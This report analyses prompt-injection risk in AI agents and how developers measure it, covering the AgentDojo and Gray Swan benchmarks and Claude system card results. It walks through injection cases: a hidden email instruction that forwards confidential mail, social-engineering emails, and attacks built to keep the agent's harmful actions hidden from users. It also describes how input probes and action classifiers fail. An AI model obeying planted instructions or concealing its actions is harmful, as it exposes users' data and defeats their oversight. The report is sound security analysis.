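# What frontier AI developers publish about agent security, and what other developers can reuse

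## AI agents, prompt injection and the documents that describe the risk

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside content and take actions such as sending email or running code. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes agents in much the same way. Current agents include chat assistants with access to a person's accounts, agents that browse the web, coding agents that work on a programmer's machine, and custom agents that other companies build from a developer's kit.

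The best-known security problem of agents is prompt injection, an instruction planted in text the model reads. It is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it arrives through a web page, document, email or tool result. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He complains that many people now use the term for jailbreaking, where a user talks a model out of its own rules, and that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they think it only embarrasses someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the viewer, could steer the Bing chat assistant in Microsoft's browser.

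Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers of the most capable models publish a good deal about how well their agents resist prompt injection. Other companies build agents on the same models and need to know how much of this material applies to their own products.

### One email, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a vendor. The message looks ordinary, but its sender has used white text on a white background to instruct the assistant to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before writing the summary. Anthropic uses almost the same example in a post on browser agents that it published with its model Claude Opus 4.5.

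The model can only produce text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from next. So the harness fetches the vendor's message and adds it after the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model can read the planted paragraph even though its white colour hides it from the user.

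The model now has one long sequence of text, and according to Willison, language models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. If the model follows the planted paragraph, it next requests a search of the mailbox. The harness runs the search because the user gave the assistant access to mail. The model then requests that the matching messages be sent to the attacker's address, and the harness sends them. Finally, the model writes the summary the user asked for. The user has no reason to suspect anything unless they look in the sent folder.

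Every tool in this story worked as designed. The flaw is hard to patch because it comes from mixing trusted instructions with untrusted data, not from a faulty line of code that could be corrected. Greshake and colleagues compare letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run arbitrary code. They also point out that an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread the injection to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

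Prompt injection does not require hidden text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a dull follow-up about restructuring materials, but partway through it says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI concludes that the most effective attacks now look like social engineering, the kind of deception that works on people. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot leak files. It is less clear how often criminals use prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) that it had not yet seen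 significant adoption of the technique by attackers.

An email assistant is an unusually good target because it combines what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data (the inbox), exposure to untrusted content (any stranger can write to it), and a way to communicate with the outside (sending mail). Removing any one of the three stops this particular theft. For a similar email attack, the Frontier Model Forum considers letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the part of the inbox it can reach, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each of these makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that ignores unknown senders will miss new customers. Outgoing channels are also easy to overlook, since a tool that loads an image from a web address can send out stolen text inside the address.

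The trifecta is a rule about data theft, but attackers can also do damage without private data. By following an attacker's instructions, an agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones, and an agent researching apartments can recommend the attacker's listing.

### Four places for a defence

A defence can act on the model's training, on incoming text, on outgoing actions, or on what the agent can access at all.

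Training is the earliest defence. Anthropic says it exposes Claude to injections in simulated web content during training and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply. OpenAI trains its models on what it calls an instruction hierarchy, so that they distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. In the email example, a successfully trained model reads the white paragraph and carries on summarising. Training makes a hijack less likely but does not rule it out.

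Checks on incoming text usually rely on a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to flag likely injections. Opinions differ on how well this works. OpenAI writes that such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Willison is harsher about products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Anthropic, however, reports large gains from better safeguards of this sort in its browser product. Both companies may be right, since Anthropic measured the gain against an attacker that combines techniques already known to work, while OpenAI is describing messages written to pass as normal business.

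A check on outgoing actions would stop the forwarding even if the assistant were fooled. OpenAI's version for ChatGPT, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. A known weakness of confirmation is that people approve requests without reading them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that some forms of human approval may create only the illusion of oversight.

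Limits on what an agent can access work whatever the model outputs. For example, an assistant that summarises mail cannot forward it if it has no tool for sending mail. Other examples are the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, and the "logged-out" mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which lets an agent start work without being signed in to the user's accounts. The Forum's brief calls such fixed limits deterministic, as opposed to probabilistic defences such as classifiers, and advises against relying on detection alone. That advice seems right, particularly for small teams, since any of them can leave out a tool but hardly any can retrain a frontier model.

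### What an attack success rate counts

Developers mostly report how well these defences work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. This rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as an attack.

The same test results can give different attack success rates, depending on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. In a hypothetical test, each of 10 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and is attempted 10 times. If 10 of the 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario, which counts a scenario if at least one attempt works, is also 10% if all the successes are in one scenario, but 100% if each scenario has one.

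The success rate per scenario also rises with the number of attempts. An attack with an independent 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent in this way. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had carried the same independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have kept failing while others succeeded easily.

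Averages also hide differences in severity. CAISI's average gave equal weight to all five tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

Tests also differ in whether their attacks are fixed or adaptive. A fixed set of attacks is written in advance and run against every model. It takes little effort to run and makes comparison easy, but a developer can train against it, and a real attacker can read the results and try something else. An adaptive attacker, whether a person or a program, changes its attacks according to how the target responds. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's automated attacker tries an injection in simulation, gets feedback, changes the injection and runs it again, repeating this several times.

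When CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the strongest attack already in a public test succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the test's office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, so these figures are no guide to current models, but the gap is a good reason to distrust a low success rate that comes only from a fixed set of attacks. Adaptive test results depend on the attacker's skill and persistence, however, so two companies' figures are hard to compare.

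### The documents, and who can use them

Figures like these appear in several kinds of publication. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model or product on its tests, risks and safeguards. A red-team result describes what happened when people or programs attacked a system to test it, and may come from the developer or from outsiders. An engineering account, such as OpenAI's description of Safe Url, explains how a defence works and why its builders chose it, often with few or no measurements. Other people can run released code or models, such as the additions to the public test that CAISI put online. An incident report describes an attack or failure that happened outside a test.

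The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what the model is for and what it is not for. The card would also break down the model's performance by groups such as age, sex and skin type, because commercial face recognition had failed badly on some groups and nobody had documented it. The paper's examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. None of the nine suggested sections is about deliberate attacks, and companies could leave private information and proprietary training techniques out of the card.

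A model card describes one component of a product that usually contains others. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine and the system to a car. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) described the whole system, starting with the one that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) credited both model cards and system cards in a footnote and extended the analysis to protections outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

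Developers have never agreed on a name for these documents. Google still calls its documents model cards, while Microsoft publishes "transparency notes". Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that the lack of a common format makes products hard to compare. Mavračić (2025) observes in *Policy Cards* that model cards and system cards describe how a system was built and tested but do not set rules for how it must behave once deployed.

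This last point matters most to downstream developers, the companies or people who build products on a model made by someone else. They typically reach the model through a programming interface and supply their own harness. They get the benefit of the model's training, but may not get the classifiers, link checks and confirmation screens, which often belong to the maker's own products. OpenAI, for example, describes its security protections as "tailored on a per-product basis". In Anthropic's browser test, the improved safeguards cut the attack success rate to a fifth or less of the rate for the model alone, on each of four models. A company building its own browser agent on one of those models should start from the rate for the model alone, though that rate was measured in Anthropic's setup and may not hold in another harness.

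The Frontier Model Forum gives whoever deploys the agent responsibility for sandboxing, narrow permissions, checks on inputs and outputs, monitoring and, where appropriate, logging. Deployers cannot easily copy how model developers test. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI can see inside its own models, knows its defences in detail and has the computing power to run simulated attacks continuously, advantages that most businesses building on its models lack.

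## Shared attack tests: the Gray Swan competitions and public benchmarks

Some of the attack success rates that developers publish come from shared tests, so readers can compare different companies' models on the same attacks. AgentDojo, one of these tests, is public and anyone can run it. Others grew out of competitions in which members of the public win money for hijacking agents. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, hosts these competitions on its website.

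### AgentDojo, a public test bed

AgentDojo tests agents in a simulated office. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *AgentDojo* (2024) with 97 everyday tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve email, calendars and files, a bank account, travel bookings, or the team chat program Slack. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while text in one of those emails tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's instructions appear where a stranger's text would naturally turn up, such as the body of an email or a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 such pairings, presumably because the test bed has grown.

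AgentDojo scores an attack with a short program that checks the simulated accounts after the agent has finished to see whether the email went out or the money moved. No language model judges the agent's answer, which removes one source of error. AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary user request. If an agent cannot make a bank transfer even when the user asks, its failure to make one for an attacker is no evidence that it is secure.

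Developers can run AgentDojo without special access. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on all four groups of tasks, using the same commercial service to reach every model. But AgentDojo covers only agents that read text and call tools, not agents that write code or operate a screen, and its creators describe its attacks as relatively simple. CAISI's new attacks worked far better than the existing ones when it used AgentDojo to test a 2024 Claude model.

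### What a fixed test can miss

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, so it is not peculiar to one model. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism of current testing comes partly from inside the companies whose system cards report such tests.

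Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues attacked each one with methods adjusted to its design, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The methods included automated searches that try an attack, score the result and improve on it, and an online competition with more than 500 participants. On AgentDojo, two defences that rearrange or mark the text given to the model had held the success rate of the benchmark's own attacks to as little as 1%, but an automated search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

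A fixed test can give much better evidence of weakness than of strength. A defence that fails against old attacks is certainly weak, but one that passes may only suit the attacks its designers could look up. Fixed tests are still worth running because they show when a new version of an agent has become worse at resisting attacks it used to resist.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much it would cost. Their figures are therefore not a guide to how often a criminal with little time and money would succeed. They are also not a ranking of the 12 defences, because the team mostly evaluated each defence on its own original test.

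### The Agent Red Teaming competition

Nasr and colleagues consider human red-teamers the most effective attackers, but expensive. A public competition can attract many of them while paying only those who do well. Gray Swan ran its Agent Red Teaming (ART) competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sponsored it with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

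*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, some unreleased, and that over 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Gray Swan introduced the 44 scenarios in four weekly waves, and prizes totaled $171,800. An automated judge ruled on each attack first, and participants could appeal to human experts. According to Gray Swan (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, joined UK AISI as a judge in April.

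ART covered direct attacks as well as indirect injections. In one scenario, the participant talks directly to an assistant at a medical practice and tries to obtain another patient's records. In another, the participant tries to make a sales agent charge ten times the legal price for insulin. Willison would call much of this jailbreaking. Other scenarios let participants plant instructions in outside data. These indirect attacks succeeded in an average of 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Across both types, about 3.4% of the 1.8 million individual attempts succeeded.

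Participants successfully attacked every model repeatedly, though Claude models were the most resistant. Larger or more capable models were not consistently more secure, so a company choosing a model can't rely on reasoning scores in place of a security test.

### How ART became a benchmark, and why Anthropic dropped it

After the competition, Zou and colleagues turned the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark for comparing models. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge, then took up to five for each combination of scenario and model. They replayed the resulting 4,700 attacks against 19 models. With a single attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most models came close to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, neither of which had been in the competition, were vulnerable too, so many of the attacks must have worked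 on models other than the ones they were written for.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition's results, Zou criticizes existing benchmarks for using attacks that do not adapt. The ART benchmark has the same weakness. People adapted its attacks to the models of spring 2025, but nobody adapts them to a model released a year later.

Anthropic reported ART results as the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts, using 19 scenarios with indirect attacks. The test was once hard for its models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for that model on a Gray Swan benchmark, probably ART. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that its models had been near the maximum score for several releases. It reported ART for the last time in that card and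 left it out of the July card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explained that ART no longer helped much in distinguishing successive Claude models or comparing them with other developers' models.

The first half of that explanation is convincing, because a test that every new model passes cannot show whether the newest one is better. The second half is less convincing. Sonnet 5 still outperformed every non-Claude model in the final ART results, and readers can no longer follow this measure from one release to the next. The near-perfect scores may mean that Claude models have become much better at resisting injections in general, or that their training has caught up with the kinds of attack used in early 2025. A test with newer attacks can help distinguish these possibilities.

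### The Indirect Prompt Injection competition

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect attacks. It lasted three weeks in late 2025, had a prize pool of $40,000 and attracted 464 participants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

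The competition's main novelty was requiring attacks to stay hidden from the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing message makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user can undo the change if the agent mentions it, but will miss the deadline if the reply looks normal. Users could inspect a log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complicated for this to work in practice.

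To enforce the rule, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible reply, including how well it concealed the attack. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, so the secrecy requirement did not apply to them.

Participants succeeded against every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way in 8.5% of attempts, the highest rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5%, the lowest. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also well below most of the field. The Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 4.8%, although it is about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of scientific knowledge. Counting by scenario makes the differences look larger still. At least one attack worked in every scenario in which participants faced Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek V3.1, but in only 13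 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5. (The 37 leave out four scenarios from an opening round.)

Successful attacks against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas, but they were very unevenly spread among participants. One attack template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one participant submitted all 63 attacks that used it. Without that participant, several models might have looked more secure.

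#### What the rates mean outside the competition

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong. The rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker who concentrates on one target could do better than the average participant. Participants did have information that a real attacker usually lacks, since they could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. This is a fair reason to expect lower rates in practice.

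*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post on Gray Swan's website that ends by offering the company's products, argues that even a 0.5% rate is serious because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the rate applies to attacks, and most emails are not attacks. The harm depends on how many injections an agent encounters, which the competition was not designed to measure.

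The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them run by default, so the rates describe models, not finished products. Most models also ran without "thinking", the mode in which a model works through a problem before it answers. When the organisers replayed attacks on Kimi K2 with and without thinking, it was somewhat more robust with thinking, but one model is not enough to show how thinking affects the others.

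#### The parts played by governments and laboratories

Gray Swan hosted the competition, built the benchmark and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. UK AISI and CAISI gave feedback on the scenarios and the scoring. The paper's authors include employees of all six organisations, but nobody from Google.

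Anthropic, which proposed the competition, also had the models that did best in it. Participants saw only anonymous model names, in an order that differed from person to person, and a program decided most of what counted as success, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have biased the attacks or the judging. Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.5% compared with 4.8% for tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because the coding scenarios came from real sessions and may have resembled the models' training data. A developer whose training data more closely resembled the scenarios would still have had an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

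### From the competition to the IPI benchmark

The name "IPI benchmark" can refer to two different sets of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues made the first from the late-2025 competition by taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed the set against the 13 original models and two others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. The difference is too large to be due to chance, though the exact percentages are uncertain because only 44 of the attacks had broken Opus 4.5.

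The second set, used in Anthropic's recent system cards, builds on this finding about transfer. It comes from a new round of the competition in early 2026, with 28 new scenarios in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending the user's money. After removing duplicates, the makers kept 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between the target models. An attack that works on several models is more likely to exploit a weakness they share, so it is also more likely to work on a model built after the attack was written. Anthropic reports attack success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, and says the benchmark provides more signal than ART at low numbers of attempts.

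Scores on this benchmark are not fully comparable across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were targets in the round that supplied the attacks, so people had refined some of the attacks against them. Newer models face only attacks developed against other models, which makes them look more secure by comparison. Anthropic therefore marks the results for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable. Anthropic also tests its own models without extra safeguards but tests competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards, and this could make Claude look less secure by comparison.

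The 1,130 attacks are also fixed, so the benchmark may stop being useful, as ART did. In July 2026, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was already only 2.0% within 15 attempts, though other developers' models were still much more vulnerable. Gray Swan therefore keeps running new rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published with its model Beam, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. People also attack the newest models directly in live contests, including one with 11 new scenarios for Claude Sonnet 5. The Beam report describes another contest, lasting three weeks, that targets agents in the harnesses customers use, which would help cover what tests of the model alone miss.

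### What outsiders can obtain

| Test | Open to anyone | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks, simulated accounts, attacks and scoring code | Nothing |
| ART benchmark | Five example agents, with their instructions and tools, in the paper | The attacks behind the private leaderboard |
| IPI competition, late 2025 | Scenarios, judging code and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL | Nearly all other successful attacks |
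| IPI benchmark, early 2026 | A general description in Anthropic's system cards | The 1,130 attacks |

Zou and colleagues' plans for ART are not entirely consistent. They write that they will release the test cases, but also that ART will remain a private leaderboard with regular updates. They want to stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks, and to keep working attacks away from people who would use them.

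UK AISI and CAISI receive all the data from the late-2025 competition. Each participating laboratory receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, to train better defences. Dziemian writes that the rest is withheld to keep the benchmark useful for later evaluations. Outside researchers can run their own attacks in the released scenarios and ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on the full set.

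Gray Swan chose the 95 public attacks because they did not transfer to any closed model (one that customers can reach only through its maker's service). That makes them safe to publish but nearly useless for testing an agent built on Claude or GPT, because the agent will probably resist almost all of them. A developer who can write new attacks, or find someone who can, will get more value from the scenarios and the judging code.

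When attacks are withheld, readers cannot check the results that developers publish. The two government institutes could rerun the full late-2025 set, but ordinary customers have to trust the published rates. It is also unclear who holds the newer set. Anthropic writes in its cards that "we selected" the 1,130 attacks, which leaves open whether the company has copies of the attacks it uses to score its own models. If it does, readers also have to trust it not to train on them.

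## Anthropic's system cards: attack rates by type of agent

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, and recent cards include several pages of prompt injection results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is worth reading closely because it gives attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards. It covers three surfaces, or kinds of environment an agent works in: coding, computer use and the browser.

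These results are for Opus 5 with thinking on. "Probes" check incoming text, and "auto mode" combines them with a check on outgoing actions.

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks without safeguards | Successful attacks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | Probes: 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | Probes: 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
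| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | Auto mode: none |

The card also has figures for Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 replaced, for Sonnet 5, which came out a month earlier, and for Mythos 5, a model with restricted access.

### One attempt and fifteen attempts

Anthropic first reports results on the IPI benchmark, the fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%.

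If attempts were independent, a 0.2% success rate per attempt would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts (1 − 0.998^15), but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because a reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7%. The gap is much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give about 38% over 15 independent attempts, but Anthropic reports 20.0%.

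Attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If all the successes against Opus 5 came from one of the benchmark's 28 scenarios, where attacks worked 5.6% of the time, the average over all 28 would still be 0.2%. With 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed in that scenario 58% of the time and never in the others, for an average of 2.1%. That almost exactly matches the reported figure, though other uneven patterns would too. Attacks that rely on the same trick also tend to succeed or fail together, so a second attempt often adds less than the first.

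The 0.2% average may therefore overstate the risk for most agents that companies build on the model, and greatly understate it for an agent that resembles the weak scenario.

Opus 5 had the lowest rate in Anthropic's comparison. Over 15 attempts, Mythos 5 came next at 2.6%, and Sonnet 5 was at 5.9%. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%, and two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were at 30.4% and 43.9%. The differences in set-up favour Claude's rivals, if anyone, so they are unlikely to explain Claude's lead. Training on similar attacks might explain part of it.

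### Coding

Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from its successes and failures) and ideas from human red-teamers. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all.

With thinking on, about 45 of those attempts (0.56%) succeeded against Opus 5. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the number would have been about 27, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, as on the IPI benchmark.

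Attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 out of 40 scenarios. The rate per attempt is more relevant to an attacker who plants one injection in a public code library and waits for agents to read it. If an attacker can keep sending files to the same company's coding agent, the rate per scenario is more relevant, and at about a third it is high. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, though this only helps a company that is watching for them.

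Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, against which attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with thinking on and 17.44% with it off. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 was slightly weaker than Sonnet 5, at 0.31%, and Mythos 5, at 0.45%. These differences are small, and they are uncertain because the successful attacks were clustered.

Shade did not adapt to Opus 5, although the card presents this as a test against an adaptive attacker. Shade developed its attacks against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then ran it against the new models. The Sonnet 5 card warns that Sonnet 4.6 was one of those earlier models, so its rates should be higher than those of models Shade had not attacked before. With thinking off, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 45.26% of attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. There is no such warning about Opus 4.8, so comparing it with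 Opus 5 is probably fair.

Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are attacking and can't practise on it. That reasoning applies less to an attacker who rents access to Opus 5, builds a similar coding agent and refines attacks on it for a month. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks fitted to a particular defence work far better than older ones, and the coding table contains no attacks fitted to Opus 5.

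### Computer use

For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Shade again gets 200 attempts per scenario, but there are only 14 scenarios.

The average attack success rate for Opus 5 with thinking on is 0.54%, nearly the same as for coding. Unlike in coding, every success came from a single scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts (7.5%) worked. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios succeeded.

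Some attacks in the weak scenario still succeeded with the probes in place. With thinking on, the probes reduced the number of successful attacks from about 15 to 7. With thinking off, the number rose from 11 to 12, which Anthropic reasonably treats as noise. A company would learn more from a description of this scenario than from the average, but the card does not include one.

Fourteen scenarios are too few to say much about computer use in general. Even if they were a random sample of all computer-use tasks, one failure in 14 would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 34%, and the uncertainty is greater because they are not a random sample. Still, the improvement over Opus 4.8 on the same tasks is large. Attacks against that model succeeded in 7.14% of attempts and in 7 of the 14 scenarios.

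### The browser

Anthropic built its own browser test, which has 129 simulated environments containing attacks written by professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts at each. The agent encounters the attack in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and a program checks whether the injection achieved its goal. Anthropic says these environments never appear in training and that it selected them so that the agent always sees the attack. Otherwise, an agent that never opened the page containing the attack would count as having resisted the attack.

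The agent runs inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's products. With thinking on and no safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios. That is about 48 successes, or more than 40% of the attempts in those 11 scenarios. Attacks would probably have succeeded in more scenarios if the attacker had been allowed 200 attempts, as in the other two tests.

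With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any scenario, whether or not the model was thinking. The Decoder reported this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article limits the claim to Anthropic's own software, but its headline credits the model with a result that needed the safeguards. Attacks on Mythos 5 also failed every time with auto mode on, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded without it.

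Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but even a random sample of 129 scenarios with no failures would be compatible with about 2% of all scenarios being vulnerable. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, ran the test and reported the result. It doesn't describe any of the environments individually, so readers can't judge how closely they resemble the pages their own agents visit.

No model was best on every surface. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded without safeguards and with thinking on:

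| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 appears about as robust as Opus 5 except in the browser, where attacks on it were eight times as likely to succeed. Thinking made Opus 4.8 safer in coding but more vulnerable in the browser, where the attack success rate was 17.8% with thinking off. Developers should therefore look up the results for the surface and thinking setting that match their own agent.

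### Probes and auto mode

The two safeguards in these tables act at different times. A probe inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. If the probe misses the instruction and the model follows it, auto mode's classifier inspects the resulting tool request and can block it.

Anthropic runs probes in many of its products and offers auto mode in some of them. Claude Cowork always uses probes, even when auto mode is off. The browser table compares only the model without protection and the model with the strongest protection, so Cowork users who leave auto mode off have a published best case and worst case but no rate for their own configuration.

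The coding and computer-use tables do show what probes achieve alone. In coding, probes reduced the attack success rate by about two thirds for Opus 5 with thinking on and by 70% for Opus 4.8. They helped less in computer use, where the rate for Opus 4.8 fell by 28%, from 7.14% to 5.11%. For Mythos 5 in coding, they barely changed the success rate per attempt, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably did not cause that rise. Scenario counts likely vary a good deal between runs, because one success in 200 attempts is enough to make a scenario count as vulnerable.

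Probes alone are therefore a modest defence, at least on these two surfaces. The browser results with auto mode are far better, but Anthropic gives no figure for the classifier alone, so readers can't tell from the tables how much of the improvement comes from it.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both layers independently. An attack does have to get past both, but their failures may be related. If the probes missed 30% of attacks, the classifier missed 5%, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss only 1.5%. The combined rate would be higher if the same attacks tended to get past both. For example, a message that passes for ordinary business, such as the compliance email that OpenAI reproduced, could look harmless when it arrives and lead to an action that looks routine. The card also does not make clear whether the attackers had practised against the probes or the classifier.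 Attacks that worked on an unprotected model may not be the best ones to use against a protected model.

The Opus 5 card gives no false-alarm rate for either layer. A safeguard that blocked every action would also score zero in the browser test, so a buyer needs to know how often auto mode interrupts legitimate work before comparing it with other defences.

Changes in safeguards can also make two figures for the same model look inconsistent. Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards in that model's own card, but 0.08% in the Opus 5 card. The later figure is one success in 1,290 attempts and covers auto mode, which combines probes and the classifier. The earlier figure probably covers probes alone. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic labelled the protected coding and computer-use results "with safeguards", and the same numbers for Opus 4.8 reappeared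 a month later under "with probes enabled". If the browser label meant the same thing, the rate fell because Anthropic added the classifier, since the model had not changed.

### People attacking the newest model

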